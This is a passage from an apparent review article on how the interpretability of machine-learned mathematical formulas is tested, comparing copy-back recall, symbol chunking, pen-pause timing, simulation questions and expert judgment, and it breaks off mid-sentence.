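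Adults who are better at recognizing how algebraic symbols are conventionally combined also tend to be better at mathematics. *Knowledge of Mathematical Symbols Goes Beyond Numbers* describes a timed test in which 58 adults distinguished conventional combinations such as x² from unconventional ones such as ²x. Their scores predicted how well they did at arithmetic, algebra and word problems. However, this finding is about differences in people's mathematical skill, and someone who is good at mathematics may still not understand a particular formula.

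Ranney's own experiments tested an earlier stage of reading. For a small fraction of a second, he showed students a string of seven characters that was either valid algebra, such as 3(xy+6), or a rearrangement that broke the rules. He then asked which of two letters or two digits had been in a certain position. The 16 students were right 74.0% of the time for algebra and 73.7% for the rearranged strings, so valid structure made almost no difference to their accuracy.

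In a second experiment with 14 students, he sometimes asked only whether the position had held a letter or a digit. Structure did help with this question, as the students were right 77.6% of the time for algebra and 70.1% for the rearranged strings. They were also much better at identifying letters in real words than in nonwords (85.9% against 67.9%), so the method could detect an effect of context on individual characters.

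A reader can use algebraic structure to infer that a number follows the minus sign in x/(y−1), but not that the number is 1. Ten seconds is far longer than Ranney's displays lasted and gives people time to read every character. But if they forget one, structure can only help them replace it with the right kind of symbol. This is a particular problem for formulas learned from data, which often contain constants that look arbitrary.

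### Experts also remember random material better

Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts keep some of their advantage when the material is random, whereas a simple version of the chunking argument would predict that they lose all of it. They collected 55 experiments from fields including chess, music and programming, and the experts did better on random material in 49 of them. Across the 28 samples with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. For programming alone, it was 0.36 before any such correction.

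Sala and Gobet's explanation is that shuffling leaves some small chunks intact by chance, and experts know more of these chunks. This seems to have happened in McKeithen and colleagues' experiment, where only the experts remembered some familiar parts of loops that had landed near the beginning of the scrambled program.

So an expert advantage on scrambled material is compatible with the chunking argument, provided the advantage is larger on the intact version, as it was for Shneiderman's first listings and for Meier and colleagues' numbers. But it weakens the step from recall to understanding. If experts can remember familiar fragments of a program that makes no sense, some of their success with a real program must also come from recognising fragments. Likewise, a reader might remember log(x) and (y−1) as units wherever they occur, and copy a formula correctly without having thought about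 the whole.

### The missing control for learned formulas

Icke and Rosenberg tested only one group of readers and used no scrambled formulas, so their results can't show whether people understood a formula or only noticed patterns in its symbols. For example, far more people correctly copied log(x)+log(y)−log(t)−log(x) than ((t·x)/u)−((y−z)/x), although the two formulas are the same size. The first may be easier because readers see four logarithms, added and subtracted, or because "log" and a pair of parentheses occur four times. People can exploit that repetition without knowing what a logarithm is, much as Shneiderman's participants exploited repetitive lines of FORTRAN.

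A scrambled version would help to decide. If "log" counts as one symbol, the formula has 19 symbols, and one random order of them is

x)log(−)ylog((+t)log−x)(log

This string has exactly the same symbols, repeated just as often, but it isn't algebra. If repetition of symbols were all that mattered, people would copy it about as well as the original. (It does happen to contain −x, the sort of small chunk that Sala and Gobet say survives shuffling.)

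The experiment would also need two groups of readers, say 20 people who use logarithms at work and 20 who know basic algebra but have never studied logarithms. Suppose the first group reproduces an average of 17 symbols of the real formula and the second group 11, but they reproduce only 7 and 6 symbols of the scrambled version. The first group's lead falls from six symbols to one, so most of its lead on the real formula comes from knowing the structure. If the groups instead reproduce 12 and 6 symbols of the scrambled version, the lead is six symbols both times, and the first group may just have better memories or write faster.

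Exact-match scoring wouldn't work here because hardly anyone could reproduce all 19 scrambled symbols after ten seconds. Both groups would score close to zero, which would hide any difference between them. Partial credit, such as the error rate that Awde and his co-authors used, would avoid this. It would also be sensible to use many formulas and show each person only one version of each.

Even a clear result in favour of structure would not show that people who reproduce a formula understand it. In log(x)+log(y)−log(t)−log(x), the first and last terms cancel, so for any positive x the formula equals log(y)−log(t). A reader could group the four logarithms and copy all 19 symbols without noticing that x does not affect the answer. A reader who did notice might write log(y)−log(t) and be marked wrong.

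## The case that copying measures the reader's memory and skill

Readers can group a formula's symbols correctly without knowing what the formula does. A correct copy may therefore show only that they could hold the formula in memory, or that they were used to the notation. On this view, a copying score reflects the reader's memory and skill at least as much as it reflects the formula.

### Memory load in the 2012 results

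Icke and Rosenberg's participants correctly copied the nine formulas with up to seven nodes in 171 of 180 attempts (95%), but they correctly copied the 16 longer formulas in only 111 of 320 attempts (35%).

A limit on memory would produce this kind of drop. Someone who can hold four chunks in memory can usually copy any formula that divides into four or fewer. If a formula has six, they lose at least two, and exact-match scoring counts the whole copy as wrong if even one is missing. Scores should therefore stay high as long as the formulas fit in memory, then fall quickly.

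People correctly copied only 38% of the 12-node formulas, a much steeper decline than random slips would cause. If they had a 99% chance of getting each node right, however long the formula was, they would have correctly copied about 95% of the five-node formulas and 89% of the 12-node ones. Each node must therefore have become harder to reproduce as the formulas got longer.

Still, the fall is less abrupt than the two overall percentages suggest:

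| Size (nodes) | Number of formulas | Correct copies | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 | 9 | 171 of 180 | 95% |
| 8–9 | 3 | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| 10 | 3 | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| 11 | 3 | 21 of 60 | 35% |
| 12 | 3 | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| 16–19 | 4 | 3 of 80 | 4% |

This pattern could come from 20 people with different limits, each copying everything up to their own limit and nothing beyond it. It could also come from everyone becoming steadily less reliable. Icke and Rosenberg published only the total for each formula, which fits both explanations.

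The drop for longer formulas could also have causes other than a memory limit. Participants had ten seconds for every formula, which is two seconds per node for a five-node formula but about half a second for a 19-node one. Some people may not have finished reading the longest formulas. Longer formulas also tend to be harder to understand, so someone who thinks copying shows understanding would predict the same drop.

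The limit cannot be a simple count of symbols either. The sum of logarithms and the difference of two fractions both have 11 nodes and 19 written symbols (counting "log" as one), yet far more people copied the logarithms correctly. If memory explains the difference, people must have stored the logarithms in fewer or easier pieces.

An experiment with meaningless strings gives a rough idea of how much people hold in memory at a time when they copy without understanding. In *Some Determinants of Chunk Size in Sequential Behavior*, Cheng and Albehaijan (2020) had 52 people copy strings of about 40 characters in which random letters alternated with random digits. Participants could see the string only while holding down a key, which they released to write. On average, they wrote about four characters per look. When the characters were evenly spaced, four was also the most common number for most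 individuals, and most of the others usually wrote three or five.

By comparison, 18 of the 20 people in the 2012 experiment reproduced all seven characters of x/(y−1). This may be because algebra is easier to group than random characters. But the people copying strings had little reason to memorize as much as they could, because they could look again whenever they liked, while Icke and Rosenberg's participants had one look and ten seconds to rehearse.

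### What blind readers left out

In *How Blind Individuals Recall Mathematical Expressions in Auditory, Tactile, and Auditory–Tactile Modalities*, Riga and Kouroupetroglou (2024) treated recall as a test of memory. They didn't measure participants' mathematical ability, because the task required no calculation.

Sixteen blind people, with an average age of 21, took part in three sessions. In one they listened to a synthetic voice reading the expressions, in another they read the expressions in braille, and in the third they did both. They went through each expression once, then used a braille machine to write down what they remembered. Each session had 25 expressions, ranging from short sums to integrals and limits. The three sets had matching structures but different letters and operators, so that people couldn't learn the expressions from one session to the next.

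Riga and Kouroupetroglou counted every missing, wrong or extra element as an error. They found 5,408 errors in 1,200 attempts, or about 4.5 per attempt. Most were omissions, even though the researchers had asked participants not to leave out parts they were unsure about. We would expect this if people could not remember the whole formula. Misunderstanding a formula seems more likely to produce the right symbols in the wrong arrangement, although a confused reader may also leave things out.

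The same participants scored very differently on formulas with the same structure, depending on the medium. They made 2,403 errors after listening, 1,606 after reading braille and 1,399 after doing both. Reading the braille took 46 seconds on average, compared with eight seconds for the recordings, so either touch or the extra time could have helped.

Riga and Kouroupetroglou conclude that braille helps students "understand and recall" expressions, but they tested only recall. People might well understand less of a formula that goes past in eight seconds, though the error counts don't measure this.

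They measured complexity by counting structural elements (such as fractions and exponents), letters, numbers and operators, with totals from 7 to 46. Errors rose in a straight line, with roughly one more error for every two extra elements. This doesn't match their summary, which also reports a threshold beyond which recall rapidly gets worse. The effect of the medium did change at particular sizes. Participants did equally well in all three sessions with up to 10 elements, generally did worse by ear from 11 to 35, and did equally badly at 46.

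The fitted lines do suggest a lower threshold, where errors begin. For listening, the line is

Errors = 0.570 × elements − 4.4

This line reaches zero at about eight elements, and the lines for the other two sessions reach zero at about nine. The number of errors can't be negative, so the straight line can apply only above that point. Icke and Rosenberg's participants also began to have trouble at around eight or nine nodes. The similarity is suggestive, though the two studies count parts differently and people in the 2012 experiment could see the formulas.

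The line is also evidence against a fixed limit on how many elements people can remember. The line predicts 7 errors for an expression with 20 elements and about 18 for one with 40. If each error is roughly one lost element, people remembered 13 elements of the shorter expression and about 22 of the longer one. With a fixed limit, they would have remembered 13 both times. Larger chunks or repetition within the longer expressions could explain the difference.

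### From pen strokes to chunks

Explaining these results by chunks can easily become circular. A researcher might infer that a formula had few chunks because people copied it correctly, then say they copied it correctly because it had few chunks. To avoid this, researchers need to determine how a person grouped the formula without relying on whether they copied it correctly.

Peter Cheng's group at the University of Sussex times people's pen movements as they copy formulas. The group aims to assess the person copying and uses the formulas only as test material. It starts from a theory of expertise that *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* attributes to Simon and Chase, in which experts can hold no more chunks in memory than novices, but experts' chunks are larger.

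Most of the group's experiments are transcription tasks, in which the formula stays in view. A pause is the time between lifting the pen at the end of one stroke and putting it down to begin the next. Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain why pauses vary by following a beginner who is copying =a²+4ab and has just taken in the first two chunks, = and a²:

1. Before the top bar of the equals sign, the beginner has to look at the formula, call up a chunk, choose its first character and prepare a stroke. The pause is long.
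2. Before the bottom bar, only another stroke is needed, so the pause is very short.
3. Before the a, the beginner has to start a new chunk, which takes longer again.
4. Before the small 2, the chunk is already in mind. The beginner only has to move on to its next character, and the pause is of medium length.

In earlier experiments, the group taught people sequences grouped into known chunks and then timed them as they wrote. The pauses averaged about 90 milliseconds between strokes of the same character, 260 between characters in the same chunk and 440 between chunks.

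The group usually summarises a person's pauses by the third quartile, the length that three quarters of the pauses fall below. Suppose a writer makes the 4 in two strokes, so that =a²+4ab takes ten strokes. A beginner who sees four chunks (=, a², +4 and ab) would make four pauses of 440 milliseconds, three of 260 and three of 90. An expert who sees a single chunk would make one pause of 440, six of 260 and three of 90. The third quartile is 440 milliseconds for the beginner and 260 for the expert.

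The median would be 260 for both. Cheng (2014) preferred the third quartile for this kind of reason. The median picks up too many of the pauses inside chunks, while a higher percentile would miss too many of the pauses between them.

Pauses are only indirect evidence of chunks, because they also depend on how each person organises their writing. Cheng and Albehaijan describe an earlier study in which 32 people wrote out memorised sentences using 23 different strategies. Strategy changed the pause before a new chunk by up to half a second, which is longer than the 440-millisecond pause in the example. The results of their own experiment were more reassuring, because people broke up visibly grouped strings in fairly consistent ways.

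### Copying as a test of the person

Cheng and Rojas-Anaya tested only four people in the group's first study of formulas, *Measuring Mathematic Formula Writing Competence* (2007). The participants were a porter with a high-school education, a postgraduate in anthropology, a postgraduate in electrical engineering and an experienced lecturer in electrical engineering. The researchers compared each person's pauses on 16 formulas with their pauses while writing their own name. Relative to this baseline, the porter paused longest, followed by the anthropology postgraduate, the engineering postgraduate and the lecturer.

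Cheng and Rojas-Anaya also included cubic formulas with wrong signs or numbers, but these errors made no consistent difference to people's pauses, apparently because nobody was checking the mathematics. All four participants did slow down when the symbols of a quadratic were jumbled. Fluent copying seems to depend on whether a formula has a familiar form, rather than on whether it is true. With four participants who had no reason to look for mistakes, this is only a hint, but it shows how someone could copy well without thinking about what a formula says.

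In the larger 2014 study, Cheng scored 20 people on their mathematical background, their answers to a short test and their confidence in those answers. He then split them into two equal groups and compared their third-quartile pauses:

| Material | More competent half | Less competent half |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and simple sums | 244 ms | 289 ms |
| Equations | 250 ms | 454 ms |

The less competent half were only slightly slower at copying numbers, so slow handwriting can't explain most of the gap on equations. The pauses didn't reliably separate people within the more competent half, and Cheng thinks the equations were probably too easy for them. One equation with a more two-dimensional layout also produced longer pauses, perhaps just because the pen had further to travel.

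In Cheng (2015), *Analyzing chunk pauses to measure mathematical competence*, twenty-two people copied equations by clicking on symbols in a grid with a mouse instead of writing with a pen. Pauses and competence had a correlation of −0.31, so better mathematicians tended to pause slightly less. The correlation strengthened to −0.60 when Cheng subtracted each person's pauses on simple number items. Differences in individual speed had apparently obscured some of the effect of skill. But this was one of several adjustments he tried, and a similar subtraction had made little difference in 2014.

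Timing also seems more informative than stroke positions. In *Assessment of Mathematical Competence by the Transcriptions of Formulas*, Cheng, Garcia Garcia and Cayton-Hodges (2022) measured the distances between strokes as 219 students copied equations. Students' competence affected these distances, but less than it affected timing.

In the 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues used data from students in introductory algebra classes at an ordinary American school. Among the about 225 students whose teachers had supplied scores, the correlation between third-quartile pauses and school scores was only 0.23, so pauses accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in scores. The group's earlier studies had found correlations of up to 0.7.

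Part of the reason may be that the 2014 participants were chosen to cover a wide range of ability, while about 90% of the school students were in the same grade. Similar people are harder to rank. Letter grades are also a coarse measure, and they reflect much besides algebraic notation.

The 2025 paper tried to improve on the third quartile by using a statistical model to identify each student's chunk-level pauses. The average length of these pauses had almost no correlation with school scores (0.001). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model may have had too little data, with only about 16 such pauses per student. They also name working memory as a possible confound, because students differ in how much they can hold in mind and in how much they choose to hold before writing. But they note that in an earlier experiment, adjusting for each person's memory capacity hardly improved the correlation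 with competence.

That experiment may have little bearing on copy-back tasks, where people can't make up for a small memory by looking again. Albehaijan and Cheng used a setup closer to copy-back, in which Java code disappeared whenever participants released a key to write. With basic code, the 12 people who knew Java better needed 16.3 looks on average, compared with 25.2 for the other 12. The more skilled group also wrote for longer after each look (10.7 seconds against 6.5), which is consistent with remembering more code each time.

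Studies that tested recall directly also found that it correlates with skill. In 1985, Sweller and Cooper reported that university mathematics students and older school pupils remembered algebraic equations better than less experienced students did. Meier and colleagues found that overall scores on their mathematical memory task had a correlation of 0.51 with scores on a mathematics test, but only 0.06 with verbal intelligence. The 0.51 correlation partly reflects the sample, which combined mathematicians with non-mathematicians. The researchers did not establish whether the task could distinguish one mathematician from another.

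Skilled people usually understand more formulas, so someone who thinks reproduction shows understanding can accept all of this. But a mathematician may copy an unfamiliar formula fluently before working out what it does.

### A score for one group of readers

If copying depends on skill, a formula's copy-back score depends on who takes the test. The result for x/(y−1), 18 correct copies out of 20, came from a group of people with graduate-level education in fields such as computer science, physics, accounting and psychology. Fourteen of them had taken a course in statistics, data mining or machine learning. A group of hospital doctors, school pupils or professional mathematicians might get a different result.

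Readers may even divide the same formula into different pieces. *Mastering algebra retrains the visual system to perceive hierarchical structure in equations* reports that people who had mastered the order of operations saw parts such as u·y as single objects, while people who hadn't mastered it did not. A few people showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they thought addition came before multiplication. In 0.2·t+u·y, such a person might group t with u. (The 12- and 13-year-olds whom Jansen and colleagues tested did tend to group symbols correctly, so a reader may not need much training to do this.)

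If a program used the 2012 results as a rule and rejected every formula with more than seven nodes, it would be applying a limit based on 20 graduates to everyone who reads its output.

### Ranking formulas with the same readers

A natural reply is that researchers often need only to rank formulas. All 20 participants in the 2012 experiment saw all 25 formulas. One participant's unusually good memory would apply to every formula, so it can't explain why x/(y−1) did better than a sum of five products.

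The 2025 school data offer some support for this case. Cheng and colleagues split the students into a more competent group and a less competent group and averaged the length of the chunk-level pauses for each formula. Some students saw slightly different versions of the second and fourth formulas.

| Formula | More competent | Less competent |
|---|---|---|
| x+y = y+x | 744 ms | 874 ms |
| (x+y)+z = x+(y+z) | 896 ms | 957 ms |
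| y = ax²+bx+c | 887 ms | 908 ms |
| (a+2)(a+3) = a²+5a+6 | 922 ms | 952 ms |
| The quadratic formula | 1,006 ms | 1,119 ms |

The less competent students paused longer on every formula, but ranking the formulas by pause length gives nearly the same order for both groups. Only the second and fourth formulas change places, and the less competent group's averages for these two are just 5 milliseconds apart.

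The reply fails when skill helps more with some formulas than with others, because whether one formula counts as harder than another then depends on who is copying. In Cheng's 2014 study, the more competent half found equations about as easy to copy as numbers, with a difference of 6 milliseconds, but for the less competent half the difference was 165 milliseconds. Similarly, when programmers copied Java, the skilled group wrote for longer after each look at basic code than at advanced code (10.7 seconds against 8.0), while for the less skilled group the difference was small and could have been chance (6.5 against 5.7).

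Formulas learned from data are likely to cause this problem, because they often mix ordinary arithmetic with functions that only some readers know. In the 2012 experiment, 12 people correctly copied log(x)+log(y)−log(t)−log(x), and 13 correctly copied (t+u+x)·(y−z). But readers who have never seen a logarithm might copy the second formula correctly much more often than the first.

A ranking also needs formulas that are neither too easy nor too hard for the group. All 20 participants correctly copied four of the 25 formulas and nobody correctly copied two others, so the scores can't be used to rank the four easy formulas against each other, or the two hard ones. Weaker readers might have separated the easy formulas, and stronger readers might have separated the hard ones.

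Copying would still depend on memory even with an ideal group of readers. Giving everyone the same formulas removes the effect of differences in memory between readers, but longer formulas still give every reader more to remember. Only one person correctly copied the sum of five letters with decimal weights, although anyone who knows basic algebra can see from its term 0.5·u that raising u by 1 raises the result by 0.5. Nineteen people correctly copied e raised to the square root of log(t²), but a person could easily do so without noticing that the formula has no real value when t is between −1 and 1.

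## The case for testing whether people can use the formula

Someone who gets a formula from a symbolic regression program can keep it on the screen for as long as they like. They need to know what it predicts for a particular patient or wine, and how the prediction would change if one measurement were different. On this view, a formula is interpretable if people can work out its output and say how it behaves, even if they can't remember it. A test should therefore leave the formula in view and ask questions about it.

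Testing whether people can use the formula also makes interpretability a claim that can turn out to be false. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of the claim that a person can correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, which a user study could refute.

### Two formulas that copying may misjudge

Only one of Icke and Rosenberg's 20 participants correctly copied the weighted sum 0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x, but the formula is easy to use without remembering which decimal goes with which letter. If t = 10, u = 2, z = 5, y = 5 and x = 10, the output is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 8. Each coefficient is the amount the output rises when its variable increases by 1, so adding 1 to u raises the output five times as much as adding 1 to t. A reader can also see that the output can't be negative unless at least one variable is.

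The 12 people who correctly copied log(x)+log(y)−log(t)−log(x) may not have noticed that x cancels out. A researcher could find out by asking what happens to the output when x doubles. The output doesn't change, but someone who missed the cancellation might say it rises. A reader who wrote log(y)−log(t) would answer correctly, despite failing the copying test. Nobody asked the participants this question, so we don't know how many of the 12 noticed.

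The shorter formula isn't quite equivalent to the original, which has no real value when x is zero or negative. A reader who remembered only log(y)−log(t) would get a question about negative x wrong unless they could check the original.

### Reading to recall and reading to act

Icke and Rosenberg's participants knew they would have to write each formula down, which may have changed how they read it. In *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, Burkhardt, Détienne and Wiedenbeck review research on how reading to recall a text differs from reading to use it. They distinguish a reader's memory of the text from their mental model of the situation it describes. Reading to recall should strengthen memory of the text, while reading to use it should strengthen the mental model.

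Some experiments with ordinary text fit this account. In a 1995 study by Mills and colleagues, people who read a procedure in order to recall it remembered it better, while people who read it in order to carry it out performed the task better.

A formula made of bare letters doesn't describe a situation, and the closest thing it has to one is how its output behaves. Someone trying to memorise the weighted sum would probably concentrate on which number goes with which letter, such as 0.1 with t and 0.5 with u. Someone planning to use it might notice that u has the largest coefficient and not try to learn the rest. The formula's low copying score could therefore be a poor measure of how well people would have understood it if they had read it for another purpose.

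The evidence from programming is weaker. Burkhardt and colleagues gave 51 programmers a program of about 550 lines. The programmers studied it for 35 minutes and answered yes/no questions, some about individual operations in the code and others about the program's goals and the things it represented. They then spent 90 minutes documenting the program or reusing parts of it in a new one, and answered more questions.

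The ten novices who reused the code improved from 63% to 75% on questions about goals and the things represented, but didn't improve reliably on questions about operations. The distinction predicts this pattern for reading to act. The experts who reused the code didn't show it, though they may already have understood enough after the first phase. The researchers had also expected people writing documentation to concentrate on the text, as if reading to recall, but the results didn't show this. Since nobody had to reproduce the program, the experiment provides only indirect evidence about copy-back tasks.

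### Asking 334 people about formulas

Virgolin and colleagues directly tested whether people could use formulas. The 1,000 computer-generated formulas in their survey used constants, up to four variables, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. The researchers simplified the formulas where possible and rejected uninteresting ones, such as those whose output never changed. They then prepared 1,000 questions about simulatability and 1,000 about decomposability. Each question had four possible answers, one of them correct. Every respondent received four randomly chosen questions of each type.

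Some simulatability questions asked which graph matched a formula with one variable. Others gave values for the variables and asked for the closest output. One used the formula

(5x₁+1) / cos(x₂−3.14)

with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The top is 41. The bottom is the cosine of 3.14, which is almost exactly −1 because 3.14 is close to π. The answer is therefore −41. The other options were −410, 410 and −20.5, so a reader needed only the sign and a reasonable estimate.

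One decomposability question was whether five times the square root of sin(x−3.14) stays within limits and is always defined for x between −1 and 1. The output stays within limits, but it isn't always defined, because the sine is negative for nearly all positive values of x and a negative number has no real square root. A reader can work this out without calculating any outputs.

The researchers emailed groups and departments at their own institutions and shared the survey on Reddit and Twitter. In about 35 days, they received 2,672 answers from 334 respondents. The sample was still too small, and too uneven in expertise, to analyze experts and beginners separately.

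### The interpretability equation

Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by four counts: a formula's size, its number of operations, its number of non-arithmetic operations (such as sines and roots), and how often one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on another, as in sin(√x). They kept the 73 groups with at least ten answers. Each group's score was the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If 75% of answers were correct and average confidence was two thirds, the score was 50%.

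They then fitted an equation to these scores:

Score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × direct nestings

The table applies the equation to five formulas from the 2012 experiment, counting squaring as non-arithmetic. The weighted sum has 19 nodes and nine operations, all arithmetic, so its predicted score is 79.1 − 3.8 − 4.5 = 70.8.

| Formula | Correct copies in 2012 (of 20) | Score predicted by the equation (%) |
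|---|---|---|
| e^√log(t²) | 19 | 49 |
| x/(y−1) | 18 | 77 |
| log(x)+log(y)−log(t)−log(x) | 12 | 60 |
| (t·x)+(u·y)+(z·y)+(x·u)+(t·z) | 2 | 71 |
| 0.1·t+0.5·u+…+0.3·x (the weighted sum) | 1 | 71 |

The formula that 19 people copied has the lowest predicted score, and the two that almost nobody copied are close to the top. Length has little effect on the predicted score in this equation. Adding another product to the weighted sum lowers the score by only 1.8 points, while putting a formula inside a cosine lowers it by at least 4.1. This makes sense for a test that leaves the formula on the screen, since a sixth product is one more easy step, but a cosine may be a step the reader can't do.

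The table is only an illustration, because nobody has answered the survey's questions about these five formulas. The survey contained no logarithms or exponentials, so the predictions treat them like sines and roots, as Virgolin and colleagues did when they later used the equation in a search program. In leave-one-out tests, the equation accounted for only about 55% of the variation in scores, with an average error of 26%. The difference between 60 and 71 is well within that error.

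The equation also can't identify a formula that is easy to calculate but hard to describe, because the researchers pooled the two types of question and assumed they were equally good measures. Multiplying by confidence also makes the result depend on how well people think they understand.

Still, other researchers share the doubt about judging formulas by length. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023), which analyses a competition between symbolic regression programs, measures simplicity by size but acknowledges that a longer expression can be easier to reason about than a shorter one.

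### Using the equation in a search

To try the equation out, Virgolin and colleagues ran a genetic programming search that optimized for both low prediction error and a high interpretability score. For comparison, they ran the same search optimizing for low error and small size. They did this 50 times on each of 13 datasets.

Each run produced a range of formulas, from the most accurate to the simplest. Near the accurate end, the search that used the equation had reliably lower error on new data for nine of the 13 datasets, with no reliable difference for the other four. Its formulas were often slightly longer but usually had fewer non-arithmetic operations. On the Tower dataset, for example, its median formula near the accurate end had nine nodes instead of six, and a training error of 0.29 instead of 0.37.

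The gain in accuracy may have little to do with interpretability. Virgolin and colleagues suggest that using four counts instead of one kept a wider variety of formulas in the population, which helped the search. They judged the resulting formulas at least as interpretable as the others, but they did so by inspecting some of them, without testing new readers. The obvious next experiment would be to give people formulas from both searches and ask the survey's questions again. Rovito, De Lorenzo and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, have since studied a system that instead learns an individual user's preferences during the search.

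### How people use linear models and rules

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018) tested a type of formula much like the weighted sum. Participants guessed what a model would predict for the price of an apartment. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or didn't. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants in this experiment found longer explanations and hidden models harder to simulate accurately. So length can matter even when nobody has to remember the formula, perhaps more than the small weights in Virgolin and colleagues' equation suggest.

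*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) examined speed and satisfaction in more detail, using experiments with rules. People saw rules that supposedly described what an alien liked to eat in various circumstances. Given the circumstances and a suggested meal, they had to say whether the meal fitted the rules, which stayed on the screen. A parallel version used medicines and symptoms. Both versions used aliens to stop people relying on what they already knew about food or medicine.

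The researchers recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of 452, mainly excluding those who had failed the practice questions. Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Satisfaction fell as the rules got longer, but accuracy changed little.

Lage and colleagues then added two tasks. In the simulation task, people chose a suitable meal themselves. In the counterfactual task, they said whether the verdict on a meal would change if one circumstance were different. Of 900 recruits, 367 met the conditions for the analysis. Again, people generally took longer with more complex rules and found them harder to use, but no change to the rules reliably affected accuracy.

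The type of question mattered more. In the experiments that varied the length of the rules, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions. People rated the counterfactual questions about one point harder on a five-point scale and got more of them wrong.

In both studies, people were also slower when the rules used a name for a combination of conditions than when they spelled out the combination each time. In the 2019 study, the difference was about 8 seconds for food and 13 for medicine. When the rules stay in view, a name saves little memory and the reader has another line to look up, so the names didn't help in the way that the idea of chunking might suggest.

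The stable accuracy scores don't prove that people can use complicated rules as well as simple ones. Both studies told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who did badly during practice, so any extra difficulty would mostly show up as slower responses. Lage and colleagues also point out that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, which could explain why their satisfaction rose with their speed.

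### Recent tests of use

Recent studies of this kind have mostly used rules and decision trees. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 people see situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man alongside a decision tree and have to infer which action the tree outputs. The study records their accuracy, response time and trust in the tree.

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, taught 99 people to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, people saw two examples with explanations, then classified six new ones without explanations. One group saw full explanations. Other groups saw simplified explanations, in which the researchers grouped details with the same effect (such as "water or mud"), left out details that didn't help tell the examples apart, or did both.

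People who saw explanations with grouped details were more accurate than people who saw full explanations. Those who saw explanations that were both grouped and shortened were also faster. Confidence didn't change reliably. The evidence is fairly thin because only 15 people received explanations that were shortened but not grouped, and the overall effect on accuracy was barely statistically significant.

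People could also no longer see the explanations when they classified the new examples, so this test of use still depended on recall. They could succeed, though, by remembering the rule in their own words.

### Arithmetic, guessing and the choice of question

Even with the formula in view, a reader calculating the weighted sum has to remember a running total while working out the next product. This is easy with the round numbers above but much harder if t = 7.3 and u = 2.9, though the reader understands the formula equally well in both cases. Similarly, someone who gets the cosine question wrong may understand the formula but not recognise 3.14 as π.

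A calculator would help with the arithmetic, but it would also let people get the right output by typing in symbols they don't understand. Rote calculation is as much of a problem for testing whether people can use the formula as rote copying is for the copy-back task. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) assesses simulatability without human readers, using a computer's running time and memory consumption as proxies. Questions about behaviour are worth including because they are harder to answer mechanically.

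People can also guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, whereas they are unlikely to write x/(y−1) by chance. Someone who guesses at a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time, and about a third of people who guessed at all eight of the survey's questions would get at least three right. On a yes/no question, like those in the alien experiments, guessing works half the time. Researchers can correct for this. If 70% of people answer a four-option question correctly, and those who don't know the answer guess at random, then about 60% knew it. Virgolin and colleagues' confidence ratings also help, because people who know they are guessing should report low confidence. But the ratings also lower a formula's score when people understand it but are cautious about saying so.

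People may also be able to answer without using the formula, for example by guessing that a larger apartment costs more. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the same problem for language models that stand in for human readers, which can bypass the explanation they are meant to use. Questions about imaginary aliens, or variables named only by letters, make such guessing harder but also make the test less like real use.

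The choice of question is a more serious difficulty, because the same formula can pass one test and fail another. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, wrote 200 questions about printed models and had a language model, GPT-4o, answer them in place of people. One of the models was the equation

y = 2.98·x₀ + 1.97·x₁ + 0.03·x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o passed three of the four example tests but failed the one that asked which input would produce a given output. People might do better or worse, but working backwards from an output is harder for them too. To find the value of u that makes the weighted sum equal 10, a reader has to calculate the other four products, subtract them from 10 and divide the result by 0.5.

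One solution is to consider what the formula's users will need to know. A doctor with a risk formula may care more about how the risk changes with blood pressure than about calculating it by hand. Another solution is to ask several types of question. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predict how an AI system will classify a curve, and later describe in their own words the pattern they think the system uses.

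The choice of question type may matter less if researchers only want to compare explanations. Lage and colleagues found that counterfactual questions were harder than simulation questions, but the same kinds of complexity slowed people down on both. It is unclear whether this holds for formulas, because Virgolin and colleagues combined their two types of question before fitting the equation. They published the survey data, so someone could score the two types separately to see whether they rank formulas in the same order.

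## The case for asking people to judge formulas

A reader can copy a formula, work out its output and still think it makes no sense. Most people could probably write down 10000x − 9999x after looking at it for ten seconds, and anyone who knows basic algebra can see that it equals x. But a scientist who got it from a symbolic regression program would want to know why it isn't written as x. People would do well on tests of remembering and using this formula, so the simplest way to find the problem is to ask them what they think of it.

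People who will rely on a formula can also tell whether it is plausible in their field. A doctor would distrust a formula in which stroke risk falls as blood pressure rises, however short and memorable it was. Size is only one of many factors experts use to judge how interpretable a model is, as de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues point out in *SRBench++* (2025).

### Measuring how a formula magnifies rounding errors

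One problem with 10000x − 9999x is that calculating it with limited precision can give the wrong answer. Suppose x = 1.234 and the person keeps four significant digits at each step. The first product is 12,340. The second is 12,338.766, which rounds to 12,340. The difference is 0, but the right answer is 1.234.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, propose a measure of this weakness, the Effective Information Criterion. They assume that every step of a calculation adds a small random error in proportion to the value at that step. They then work up the expression tree from the ends of the branches, using this equation at each node:

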